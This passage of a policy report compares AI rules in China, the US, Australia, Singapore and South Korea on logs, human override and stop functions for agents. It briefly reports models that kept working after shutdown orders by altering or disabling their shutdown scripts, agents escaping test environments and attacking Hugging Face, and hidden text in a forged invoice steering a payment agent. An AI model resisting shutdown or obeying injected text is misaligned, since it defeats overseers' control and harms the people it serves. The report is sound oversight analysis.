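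ISO/IEC's term "controllability" is narrower, since a system that people can observe and change could meet that definition and keep no records.

The Chinese word for controllability can also refer to a country's control over its technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* notes the government's emphasis on "indigenous controllability", which means less dependence on foreign chips, operating systems and software. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline shows why a government might want this independence. But a hospital could run an agent entirely on Chinese technology and still have nobody on the ward who can stop it. An assessor has to check which kind of control a text refers to, and test the log, the override and the stop separately.

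### How binding each kind of text is

Chinese authorities publish requirements in several kinds of document, and only one of those below binds companies directly:

| Kind of text | Issued by | Must a company follow it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinion | Government departments | Not directly; it guides officials and signals future rules | The May 2026 Opinions on agents |
| Framework | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | No | The AI Safety Governance Framework |
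| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | No | The July 2026 draft on agent interaction |
| Guidance document (GB/Z) | National standards authorities | No | The 2026 series on connecting agents |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | No, unless a law, contract or regulator relies on it | The generative AI safety standard |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National authorities | Yes | The planned standard on agents |

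China's Standardisation Law bans anyone from selling a product or providing a service that fails a mandatory standard. Practice guides, by contrast, are technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance, according to the preface to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on using AI safely.

Voluntary texts can still affect what companies do. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 陈 (2026), *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, calls the framework a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, even though it isn't mandatory law. A recommended standard can have more force than the framework. Providers must file with the authorities any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and the generative AI safety standard is written to support that filing. A company that ignores the standard would probably have trouble getting its service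 accepted.

### Circuit breakers for extreme situations

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the framework's appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first. The appendix calls for a "human control system" at "critical stages", so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control".

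A circuit breaker normally trips automatically when something exceeds a limit, while one-click control needs a person to act, so it makes sense to have both. But the wording doesn't define a critical stage or an extreme situation, and it sets no time limit. It also doesn't specify who may click or what the click must halt, or require a safe state afterwards.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on where an organisation uses it, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A standard could specify which levels require a circuit breaker and how quickly it must trip.

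Traceability in this line of work is mainly about identification. The first framework, from 2024, called for digital certificates to identify public AI services and labels to identify their output. Standards on labelling AI-generated content followed within about a year. A label can show that a program wrote a text, but it doesn't let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did at a particular time.

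TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also cites industry reports of models that continued a task after a user told them to shut down, in some cases by changing or disabling the shutdown script. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt a system, and whether safety tests are valid. A one-click control would therefore be a poor way to meet the framework's aim if it only started a script that the agent could change or disable.

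### The May 2026 Opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents with two other departments, those for economic planning and for industry. The Opinions divide decisions into three tiers:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them;
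- decisions that the agent may make on its own.

Under the Opinions, users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. This implies that a user can override the agent, but the Opinions don't require a particular control or specify how long the user has to act, so an override could come too late to stop a payment. The provision closest to a stop function is in the plans for development tools, which should help people discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour.

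The departments want to explore blockchain and similar technologies to make an agent's behaviour verifiable and traceable in important uses. A blockchain is much like a hash chain, but several parties hold copies, so one company can't rewrite it unnoticed. It can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

The Opinions also propose platforms where each agent would have a digital identity and a declaration of what it can do, with information about its developer, interfaces and compliance certificates. Eight guidance documents, GB/Z 185-2026, already cover parts of this. 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* lists identity codes, identity management and tool use among their subjects. Such codes could have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face stopped an attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. But they work only if agents present them honestly, and an agent that has escaped its test environment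 might not present one at all.

In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide where companies may use agents, and impose filing, testing and product recall requirements. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

Commentators give different dates for the agent rules. Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists AI agents among three regulatory developments that China introduced in July 2026. She may mean a TC260 practice guide on deploying and using agents, which is also voluntary and which USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* dates to 1 July.

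The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties, according to the unofficial full translation by Geopolitechs. They require filing, testing and recalls to proceed "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so an authority needs a legal basis outside the Opinions to punish a company. The Opinions have been government policy since May, and their legal force did not change in July.

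The filing system for agents also seems unfinished. *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a commentary in the *Legal Daily* (法治日报) on 4 December 2026, reported that a new national plan for digital development calls for improving the assessment and filing of agents.

### The drafts that could add detail

On 29 July 2026, TC260 opened a consultation on a practice guide for how AI agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists the guide's subjects as identity checks, access control, secure communication, risk management, registration and discovery, and the use of tools. The guide would recommend safeguards against impostor agents, unauthorised access and errors that spread from one agent to the next.

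That summary doesn't cover logs or human intervention. Rules on access and tools could still affect both. For example, requiring an agent to prove its identity before each tool call would give an investigator a better record. Comments closed on 12 August, and Digital Policy Alert still lists the guide as under consideration.

The project for a mandatory standard matters more. 国家标准委 (2026), China's national standards administration, approved it on 27 June as plan 20263116-Q-252, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency centre are drafting it, and TC260 is the responsible committee. Its 18-month schedule is the longest of the 29 projects in the same notice. The standard is due in late December 2027, a few weeks after the EU's duties for most high-risk AI uses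 begin.

According to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), the standard will cover agents offered to the public. It should turn broad safety limits into testable technical requirements and provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. The announcement lists information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, tool misuse and departures from the user's intention as risks, but it gives no requirements for logs, intervention or stopping. Companies designing agents now can prepare for such requirements but can't yet test their agents against them.

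### A standard with a pass mark

Chinese requirements can be specific. China's generative AI safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 kinds of risk in model output, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025.

A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. An assessor then checks the model's answers twice, once by hand and once with software, each time using at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit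 prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

Two assessors who apply these rules will usually reach the same verdict if they agree on which answers are acceptable. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so a model that scores close to 90% could pass one test and fail another. The average can also hide a serious weakness, because the bank needs only 50 questions on some risks, or 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed all of those could still score about 97% if it did well on the rest.

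The pass mark covers the text a model generates but not the model's controllability. The standard requires models that run on a user's own device to collect and keep safety logs and to support uploading or exporting them, but it doesn't set a retention period. Providers must have emergency measures and be able to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal content. The standard has no general requirement for a function that halts the model.

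One clause comes closer to a test of control by requiring that users be able to turn off the use of their input for training. The standard gives a maximum of four clicks from the main screen as an example, which an assessor can check in a minute. A stop function could have an equally plain requirement, but its pass mark would have to be well above 90%, because an emergency stop that fails once in ten attempts is dangerous.

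The standard compares well with its European counterparts on openness. Anyone can download it for free, and its preface names the main individual drafters and 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The public can therefore see which companies helped write rules for their own products.

### One agent that books hospital appointments

Suppose a company offers the same AI booking agent to patients in Shanghai and Milan. A patient asks to see a heart specialist next week. The agent searches for free appointments, sends the hospital her details and symptoms, pays a deposit and cancels an existing appointment that clashes with the new one.

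This agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which lists emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on healthcare eligibility, but not ordinary booking. The provider would have to make clear to the patient that she is dealing with an AI system, and data protection law would cover the data about her symptoms. If the agent also ranked emergency patients by urgency, the logging and oversight duties would apply from December 2027.

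Under China's Opinions, regulatory treatment depends on the setting and the possible impact. They name healthcare as a field for mandatory standards, which suggests strict treatment, but they also mention reservations as an ordinary task for customer service agents. Regulators could put hospital booking in either group, and their choice would determine whether the company faces filing and testing or mostly assesses itself.

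| Matter | Chinese texts | EU, ordinary booking | EU, emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | The user, here the patient | No AI Act rule | Overseers whom the hospital assigns |
| Permission to act | Three tiers of decisions | No AI Act rule | Oversight in proportion to the risk |
| Records | Traceable behaviour in important uses; no period in the Opinions | No AI Act duty to log | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
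| Stopping | Intervention and blocking as policy aims; circuit breakers in the voluntary framework | No AI Act duty | A halt in a safe state |
| Identity | Plans for a digital identity for each agent | No registration | Registration of the system in an EU database |
| Content test | Pass marks in a recommended standard, if the service falls within its scope | None | No general pass mark |

Under the Chinese tiers, the company in the cancelled appointment example should decide beforehand whether cancelling requires the patient's permission. If it does, the agent has exceeded its authority, even if the new appointment is better. Under European law on high-risk systems, the question would instead be whether hospital staff could notice the cancellation and reverse it. Reversing it may be impossible once another patient has the slot. The Chinese rule protects the patient's choice more directly,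 while the European one gives the hospital a clearer duty to supervise. A good design would involve asking the patient first and holding the old slot for an hour so that staff can reverse the cancellation.

The table understates China's record-keeping requirements. The Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs may show that the agent contacted the hospital at 9:14, but they may not show whether the patient approved the cancellation.

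A voluntary industry guide adds some detail for Shanghai. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) reports that the guide grades assistants from L1 to L5 and calls for human review of high-risk operations. In healthcare, an agent's advice must not replace a licensed doctor's, and patients' private data must stay strictly isolated. The booking agent could therefore suggest a heart specialist, but it shouldn't tell the patient that her chest pain is harmless and cancel the visit.

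### How much enforcement to expect

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States. Some evidence supports this. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after its first framework, and invited organisations to help write a standard on risk levels ten days after releasing its second. The mandatory project on agents was also approved quickly, seven weeks after the Opinions.

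But they also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, and that its system for evaluating advanced models lags behind the American system. Binding rules have mostly concerned politically sensitive content, which may explain why the pass marks apply to answers and not to stop functions. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation of the generative AI standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

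China still lacks a general AI law that could give the policy on agents firmer backing. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Courts may give voluntary standards some force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must show fault as well as harm. According to the court's official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers. For example, a patient's lawyer could plausibly argue that a company was at fault for ignoring a published standard on agents, though a judge might not agree.

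Industry promises are weaker. In November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a pact that calls for AI agents to be monitored and cut off when they behave abnormally. Because the pact relies on self-discipline, its value depends on whether the companies build these functions and let outsiders test them.

Many Chinese experts think fears of uncontrollable agents are overstated, according to Geopolitechs, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions, or shut it down. This is a good argument for agents that cannot override these controls, but it is less convincing for the models described in TC260's latest framework that disabled their own shutdown scripts. None of the Chinese texts described here sets a pass mark for a shutdown test.

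## Requirements in the United States, Australia, Singapore and South Korea

A government can ask for logs and stop functions without issuing product standards like those of the EU and China. The United States and Singapore rely mainly on guidance, which private companies are free to ignore. Australia has a technical standard for its federal agencies, which affects software companies mostly through government contracts. South Korea has a general AI law that binds companies but specifies little about how their systems should work.

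### Deactivation in the American framework

MANAGE 2.4 is the entry in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework that comes closest to a stop requirement. It calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, a third-party copy of the entry with advice on applying it, explains superseding as bypassing. For example, a bank could bypass its AI loan system by having officers decide from each applicant's file, disengage it by cutting its link to the program that sends decision letters, or deactivate it altogether.

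On its own, the entry has the same weakness as Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, because a system can cause harm while working as intended. The advice largely makes up for this. It lists other reasons to take a system out of service, such as a risk above the organisation's tolerance or one that nobody can fix in time. It also suggests setting thresholds for deactivation in advance, planning a backup, preserving material for investigators and deciding what a corrected system must achieve before it returns.

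But each organisation chooses its own thresholds. One bank could deactivate its system when staff overturn 5% of refusals, another could wait until they overturn 40%, and both could claim to follow MANAGE 2.4. The entry sets no time limit for the shutdown and names nobody outside the organisation to test it.

No federal official checks whether a private company follows the framework, but other rules can prompt a check. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation and substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. A company using this defence would have to convince the state's attorney general or a court that it qualifies.

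Federal agencies face firmer rules. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. If a system can't meet these practices, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's own chief AI officer grants a waiver, so agencies mostly check their own compliance.

### NIST's drafts on evaluation and documentation

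NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces draft AI 200-2, which was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. A bank could test the reversal of a refusal in one event and an emergency halt in another, but it could also use the method to test only accuracy.

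Industry prefers this flexibility. *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025), from TechNet, a network of technology chief executives, welcomed NIST's plans for a separate testing standard because the plans offered a framework instead of "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". TechNet's members would be among the companies tested, but their objection to mandatory methods is reasonable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge", so a compulsory method could lock in a poor test.

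A flexible method can also lead to testing the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues quote AI 200-2's warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". For example, a payment agent could score well on a set of written shutdown instructions even if the manufacturer's stop button was disconnected.

The other draft, AI 300-1, covers what developers publish about their datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains that "shall" has no regulatory force in the draft. A company must meet every "shall" requirement only if it claims that its documentation conforms.

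Few of the fields are compulsory even then. The model template has eight main fields, and the only one marked as required is the information that identifies the model. The default profile, which adds detail to the template, treats the fields most useful to an auditor as follows:

| Field in the default model profile | Status |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by third parties | Optional |
| Log of changes after deployment | Optional |
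| How the owner monitors the model | Recommended |
| Incident reports | Recommended if the model was already in use |
| Procedures for retiring the model | Recommended if the provider plans to deploy and operate it |
| Date on which support ends | Required if the provider has set one |

A provider that has set a retirement date must publish it but may leave out how it will retire the model safely, even though customers who depend on the model need both.

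The larger gap is that AI 300-1 covers datasets and models but not whole systems. It defines a model as the architecture and parameters alone, which excludes even the filters that check a model's output. The event log, the approval screen and the stop button belong to the system, so a company could publish conforming documentation that mentions none of them. Amironesei and Dunietz say the scope is limited because documentation of whole systems is less mature, and they ask reviewers how to widen it. In comments on an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had already urged NIST to cover systems more clearly, according to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

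AI 300-1 is also far from being a standard. NIST calls it a "zero draft", a proposal it will pass to the American committee that works with SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. The committee would then have to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 would have to accept it. NIST expects such drafts to change during this process.

### American work on agents

NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose stated aims are American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. Most of its work in 2026 has been preparatory. The law firm Pillsbury describes listening sessions for finance, health care and education, and a concept paper on how agents prove their identity and permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, continues a series of NIST blog posts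 on the same subject. A November draft (NIST, 2026) classifies attacks on agents and defenses against them, and is meant to supply common terms for later standards. It is open for comment until 18 December.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, is more specific about logs. Zhao and colleagues report that it requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which the AI Act does not. But its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log of the manufacturer's forged invoice could meet that minimum by recording "create payment" and omitting the account number that exposed the fraud.

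The most detailed American text on stopping agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It refers to "super intelligence" (SI) throughout because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. Despite the name, the document also covers agents that aren't cleverer than people. It applies mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

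The ten practices are voluntary. They call for mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", with automated enforcement of planned responses. The organisation should test its controls before deploying them and run drills. After an incident, it should collect and retain evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and verify that it has contained the agent before letting it resume. One practice is to validate and secure the monitors themselves.

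The practices cover both testing and restarting, which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act largely leaves out. However, they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. If hidden text in a forged invoice makes the payment agent send money, the agent has followed an attacker's instruction, so this is not primarily a control incident. The manufacturer still needs to stop the agent just as fast, but would have to rely on ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

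### Australia's standard for its own agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for the government's use of AI in July 2025. It has 148 criteria, about three-fifths of them marked "required" and the rest "recommended". Criterion 9, "Provide end-to-end auditability", is required. The criteria on the three properties divide like this:

| Property | Required | Only recommended |
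|---|---|---|
| Auditability | End-to-end auditability (9); logging tests (100); keeping compliance records after shutdown (145) | Version information in audit logs (21) |
| Adjustability | Defined mechanisms for human oversight and control (36); mechanisms for intervention (39); controllability tests (97) | Reducing over-reliance on the system (8); a way back to the last stable version (123) |
| Stoppability | Continuity plans (113); a decommissioning impact analysis (143); disabling the system's computing resources (146) | Alerting requirements (125) |

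The testing requirements are the best part of this list. Criterion 97 requires an agency to test human control, not just write a procedure for it, and criterion 100 requires the same for logs. The agency decides what counts as passing.

Some of the recommended criteria seem too important to be optional, such as identifying the AI system's version in the audit log. Suppose an agency uses AI to assess disability benefit claims, and a claimant appeals four months after a refusal. If the log doesn't identify the version, the agency has to work out which one was running when it refused the claim. It may be able to, because version control is required (criteria 18 and 90), but matching dates is less reliable than reading the version from the log entry.

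The criteria on shutting down a system mostly concern retiring it. They call for a plan, an impact analysis and advance notice, which make sense when an agency is replacing an old system over several months but don't help much when a system suddenly starts refusing every claimant. An agency could treat an emergency halt as one of the "intervention" mechanisms in criterion 39, but none of the 148 criteria mentions an emergency stop or a safe state.

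"Required" describes what an agency must do to meet the standard, which is not legislation and carries no fines. A separate government policy on responsible AI binds most federal agencies. Since its second version took effect in December 2025, the policy has required them to name accountable officials, register their uses of AI and assess the impact of certain uses. An agency can bind a supplier by writing criteria into its contract. Private lenders have no equivalent requirements, because the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI across the economy.

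Each agency checks its own systems, but the Australian National Audit Office can examine the agency. In February 2025, before the technical standard existed, it reported on AI at the tax office. It judged the tax office's arrangements only partly effective and found that 74% of the AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own rules called for one. An agency can evidently leave an internal rule unapplied for a long time, and in this case the public learned of it only from an outside auditor.

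### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The voluntary framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its advice falls under four headings: limiting risks before deployment, keeping people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly.

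For traceability, each agent should have an identity linked to a person, department or other agent responsible for it, and the organisation should log and monitor what the agent does. For intervention, people should approve actions at defined checkpoints, especially when an action is irreversible or high-stakes. The framework warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether the approvals work. For stopping, the organisation should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the spread of damage.

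This approach suits the manufacturer's payment agent well. The manufacturer would give the agent its own bank account, require approval for payments to new payees and restrict it to the purchasing system. If the agent failed, the restriction would protect the payroll even before anyone stopped it. The EU's high-risk duties don't cover this agent, but the Singaporean text can, because it is only advice and can extend to low-risk agents without imposing a legal burden.

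It sets no retention period for logs and no maximum time for taking an agent offline. Nobody certifies compliance, though a company remains liable under ordinary law for what its agents do. Banks may get closer attention, because in November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence, but the regulator can consider a breach when assessing how risky a bank is.

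### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 applies to companies that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services using it, in areas such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and loan screening. These companies must have a risk management plan, protect users and, as far as technically feasible, be able to explain the system's results. They must also have people manage and supervise the system, and keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. The Act's decree requires them to keep these documents for five years, and to publish the main points of their measures and contact details for the person supervising the system.

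South Korea's five-year retention period is ten times the EU's six-month minimum for logs, but it covers different records. The Korean documents describe the company's safety measures and need not show what the system did. A lender could keep every document this Act requires for five years and still have no record of how its system scored a particular applicant.

The duty of human supervision is equally general. Unlike Article 14 of the EU Act, Article 34 doesn't list the abilities to override, reverse or halt a system. Official guidance adds detail but is not law.

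Article 34 applies only to high-impact systems. Companies must assess for themselves whether a system qualifies, and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm their assessment. Before the Act took effect, the ministry indicated that a system would generally not count as high-impact if a person made the final decision, and gave highly automated driving as the main current example of one that would. On that reading, a bank could take its loan system out of Article 34 by having an officer approve each refusal. If the officer accepted every score without checking it, the applicant would lose the Act's protection even though no person had really judged the application.

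The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a very small amount for a large bank. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so they have had no practical force in 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must also manage risks throughout the model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

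### Do voluntary standards work?

A good argument for guidance is that agencies can publish it quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The European Commission requested its AI standards in 2023, and the one on logging is not due until mid-2027. Guidance is also easy to revise. The agencies labelled the October practices version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details. The EU needed an amending regulation to move its deadlines.

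Voluntary texts can also be slow. NIST announced its zero drafts in March 2025 and took 16 months to publish the first full draft on documentation, which still has to pass through two committees. The October practices were quick mainly because three agencies wrote them without seeking consensus. A text that many companies must agree on will probably take years whether or not it is binding.

The other main argument for keeping the duty optional is that requirements should fit the context. The examples above support this, since a payment agent, a benefit system and an insulin pump need different thresholds for stopping. But a binding rule can allow for these differences by requiring each provider to state its own threshold, justify it and show that the system meets it.

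The argument against voluntary standards is that companies adopt the easy parts and nobody notices when they skip the rest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores cover only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published, but buyers and regulators can't check a safeguard that a company keeps entirely secret.

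Evidence on logs and shutdown is weaker. Amazon Web Services (2026) said in slides hosted by NIST that customers lack AI-specific evidence such as records of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, said that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. Neither set of slides gives supporting data, and Amazon sells tools that collect such records. The claims are plausible, but they don't show how many companies could produce a usable log or stop an agent.

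Despite this, the White House chose another voluntary arrangement in September. Technology executives signed a separate accord on the day of the order, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes it as a framework for self-regulation.

A binding rule doesn't solve the problem if nobody enforces it. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. In South Korea, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the AI Basic Act took effect and found that only 2% had a plan for complying. The group represents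 companies that wanted lighter rules, but the figure suggests that passing the law had not yet changed much.

Whether anyone outside the company checks compliance seems to matter more than whether the text is called voluntary. Contracts can provide that check. For example, an Australian agency could refuse to pay for a benefit system until it had seen the stop function work, and could require another demonstration after every major update. Falsely claiming to conform to a NIST document could also violate consumer protection law, which bans deceptive statements.

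Contracts work less well for people who aren't party to them. A refused loan applicant didn't choose the bank's software and can't bargain for a better log, and the bank may care more about its own losses than about wrongful refusals. A small firm buying a model from a large developer also has little power to demand an inspection. These problems are a strong reason for a statute, even a short one that requires a tested stop function and usable records and leaves the methods to standards that experts can revise.

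### The four countries compared

South Korea is the only country in this group with a general statute, but Australia's voluntary-sounding standard includes more specific tests. None of the main instruments specifies how quickly a system must stop.

| Country and main instrument | Auditability | Adjustability | Stoppability | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NIST's framework and drafts; the October 2026 practices | Preserve evidence; public documentation covers models, not systems | Bypass or disengage a system | Deactivate a system; block or terminate agents | Mostly the organisation; buyers, courts or state officials where other rules refer to the texts |
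| Australia: technical standard for government | End-to-end auditability and logging tests, both required | Defined controls and controllability tests, both required | Planned decommissioning; no named emergency stop | The agency; the national audit office can examine it |
| Singapore: framework for agentic AI | Identities for agents; logging and monitoring | Human approval at checkpoints | Take a malfunctioning agent offline | The organisation; sector regulators under their own rules |
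| South Korea: AI Basic Act and decree | Documents on safety measures, kept for five years | Human management and supervision | No stop function named in Article 34; the ministry can order a violation to stop | The company; the ministry can investigate |

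## What tests can prove about logs and stop functions

Australia's technical standard requires government agencies to test their logs and controls, but lets each agency decide what counts as passing. An agency could press the stop button on its benefit system once, see the system halt and record a pass. Pressing the button 3,000 times would tell the agency more, but perhaps still not whether the button would work when the system is malfunctioning, for example by refusing every claimant.

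A sceptic could turn this doubt into an argument against certification in general:

1. A standard requires a property, such as the ability of authorised staff to halt the system in a safe state.
2. An assessor sees only documents and a sample of the system's behaviour.
3. Such evidence doesn't establish the property in conditions that nobody has tested.
4. An assessor can therefore certify a system that lacks the property.

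The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only what can happen, not how often. An inspector can also certify a lift whose brake fails a week later, and people still sensibly use lifts. The argument is more worrying the more fully its premises hold for logs and stop functions.

### What a certificate covers

Some standards don't require working logs or stop functions. A company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sell a loan system whose stop button doesn't work, because that standard covers only how the company manages its AI. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a way to fix this for AI that controls physical equipment.

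The proposal leaves the auditor's verdict unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the deployed system. For the loan system, the verdict might be "the company has a procedure for testing stop functions" and the diagnosis "nobody has tested the stop at this bank". Adding the diagnosis is a simple way to prevent a misunderstanding, although someone still has to do the test.

When a standard requires a property of the product, its wording determines whether anyone can check that property. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines two checklists for governments that buy AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. It starts from the principle that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection", and considers what well-qualified experts could establish today. Monitoring is relatively easy once someone has chosen a specific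 metric. Open problems include working out which changes in a system's incoming data matter and designing safe handovers to a person when time is short. Both affect stop functions, because people have to notice a fault and take over before a stop can help.

The six-month retention period for logs is easy to check, but nobody can fully check whether a log records every event that will turn out to matter.

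### What the assessor can examine

Assessors distinguish verification, which uses evidence to check that a system meets a stated requirement, from validation, which uses evidence to check that it serves its purpose in real use. Suppose a loan system must stop issuing credit decisions within five seconds of someone pressing stop. It could pass verification in every trial and still fail validation because a separate program keeps sending refusal letters, which the requirement does not cover.

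Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, covers both verification and validation. ISO sells the full text, and the free sample gives only the headings. The headings under verification are the process, its output, functional testing and non-functional testing, while those under validation are the process, its output and "retrospective validation". The clause is about four pages long, and two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

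In ordinary software engineering, a functional test checks what a function does, while a non-functional test checks qualities such as speed or behaviour under heavy load. For the hospital's triage system, a functional test might check that the supervising program releases the queue when the nurse takes over, and a non-functional test might check that this still works with 200 patients waiting and a slow network. In other industries, retrospective validation usually means using past records to judge a process already in use. If the term has that meaning here, the event log is part of the evidence that the stop function works, so a poor log makes it harder to show that the system can be stopped as well as audited.

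In the specification's earlier clauses, which are public, ISO/IEC recommends that designers identify the states a system should be able to reach, and that testers verify and validate the transitions to them. Each state should last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. Control counts as effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct control points and has acceptable side effects. A test report that records only "system halted" therefore omits most of what the assessor needs, including the control points used and any side effects.

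The same text concedes much of the sceptic's third premise. Nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist", and a tester can't put the system into a state that nobody has thought of.

But the second premise is too strong, because assessors can use more than documents and samples. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, a final draft that went to a vote in July 2025, also covers simulation and formal methods. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program has a property for every possible input. Such a proof is often feasible for the small program that stops a large language model, though not for most properties of the model itself.

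Suppose a stop program can be in four states: running, stopping, stopped and unconfirmed. Its connection to the payment agent can be up or down, and a payment can be absent, waiting or in progress. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, and an assessor can check all of them. If the list is complete and the real program matches the description, no combination is left untested.

The provider of the loan system can also examine every line of its own code when it assesses itself, but that assessment is not independent.

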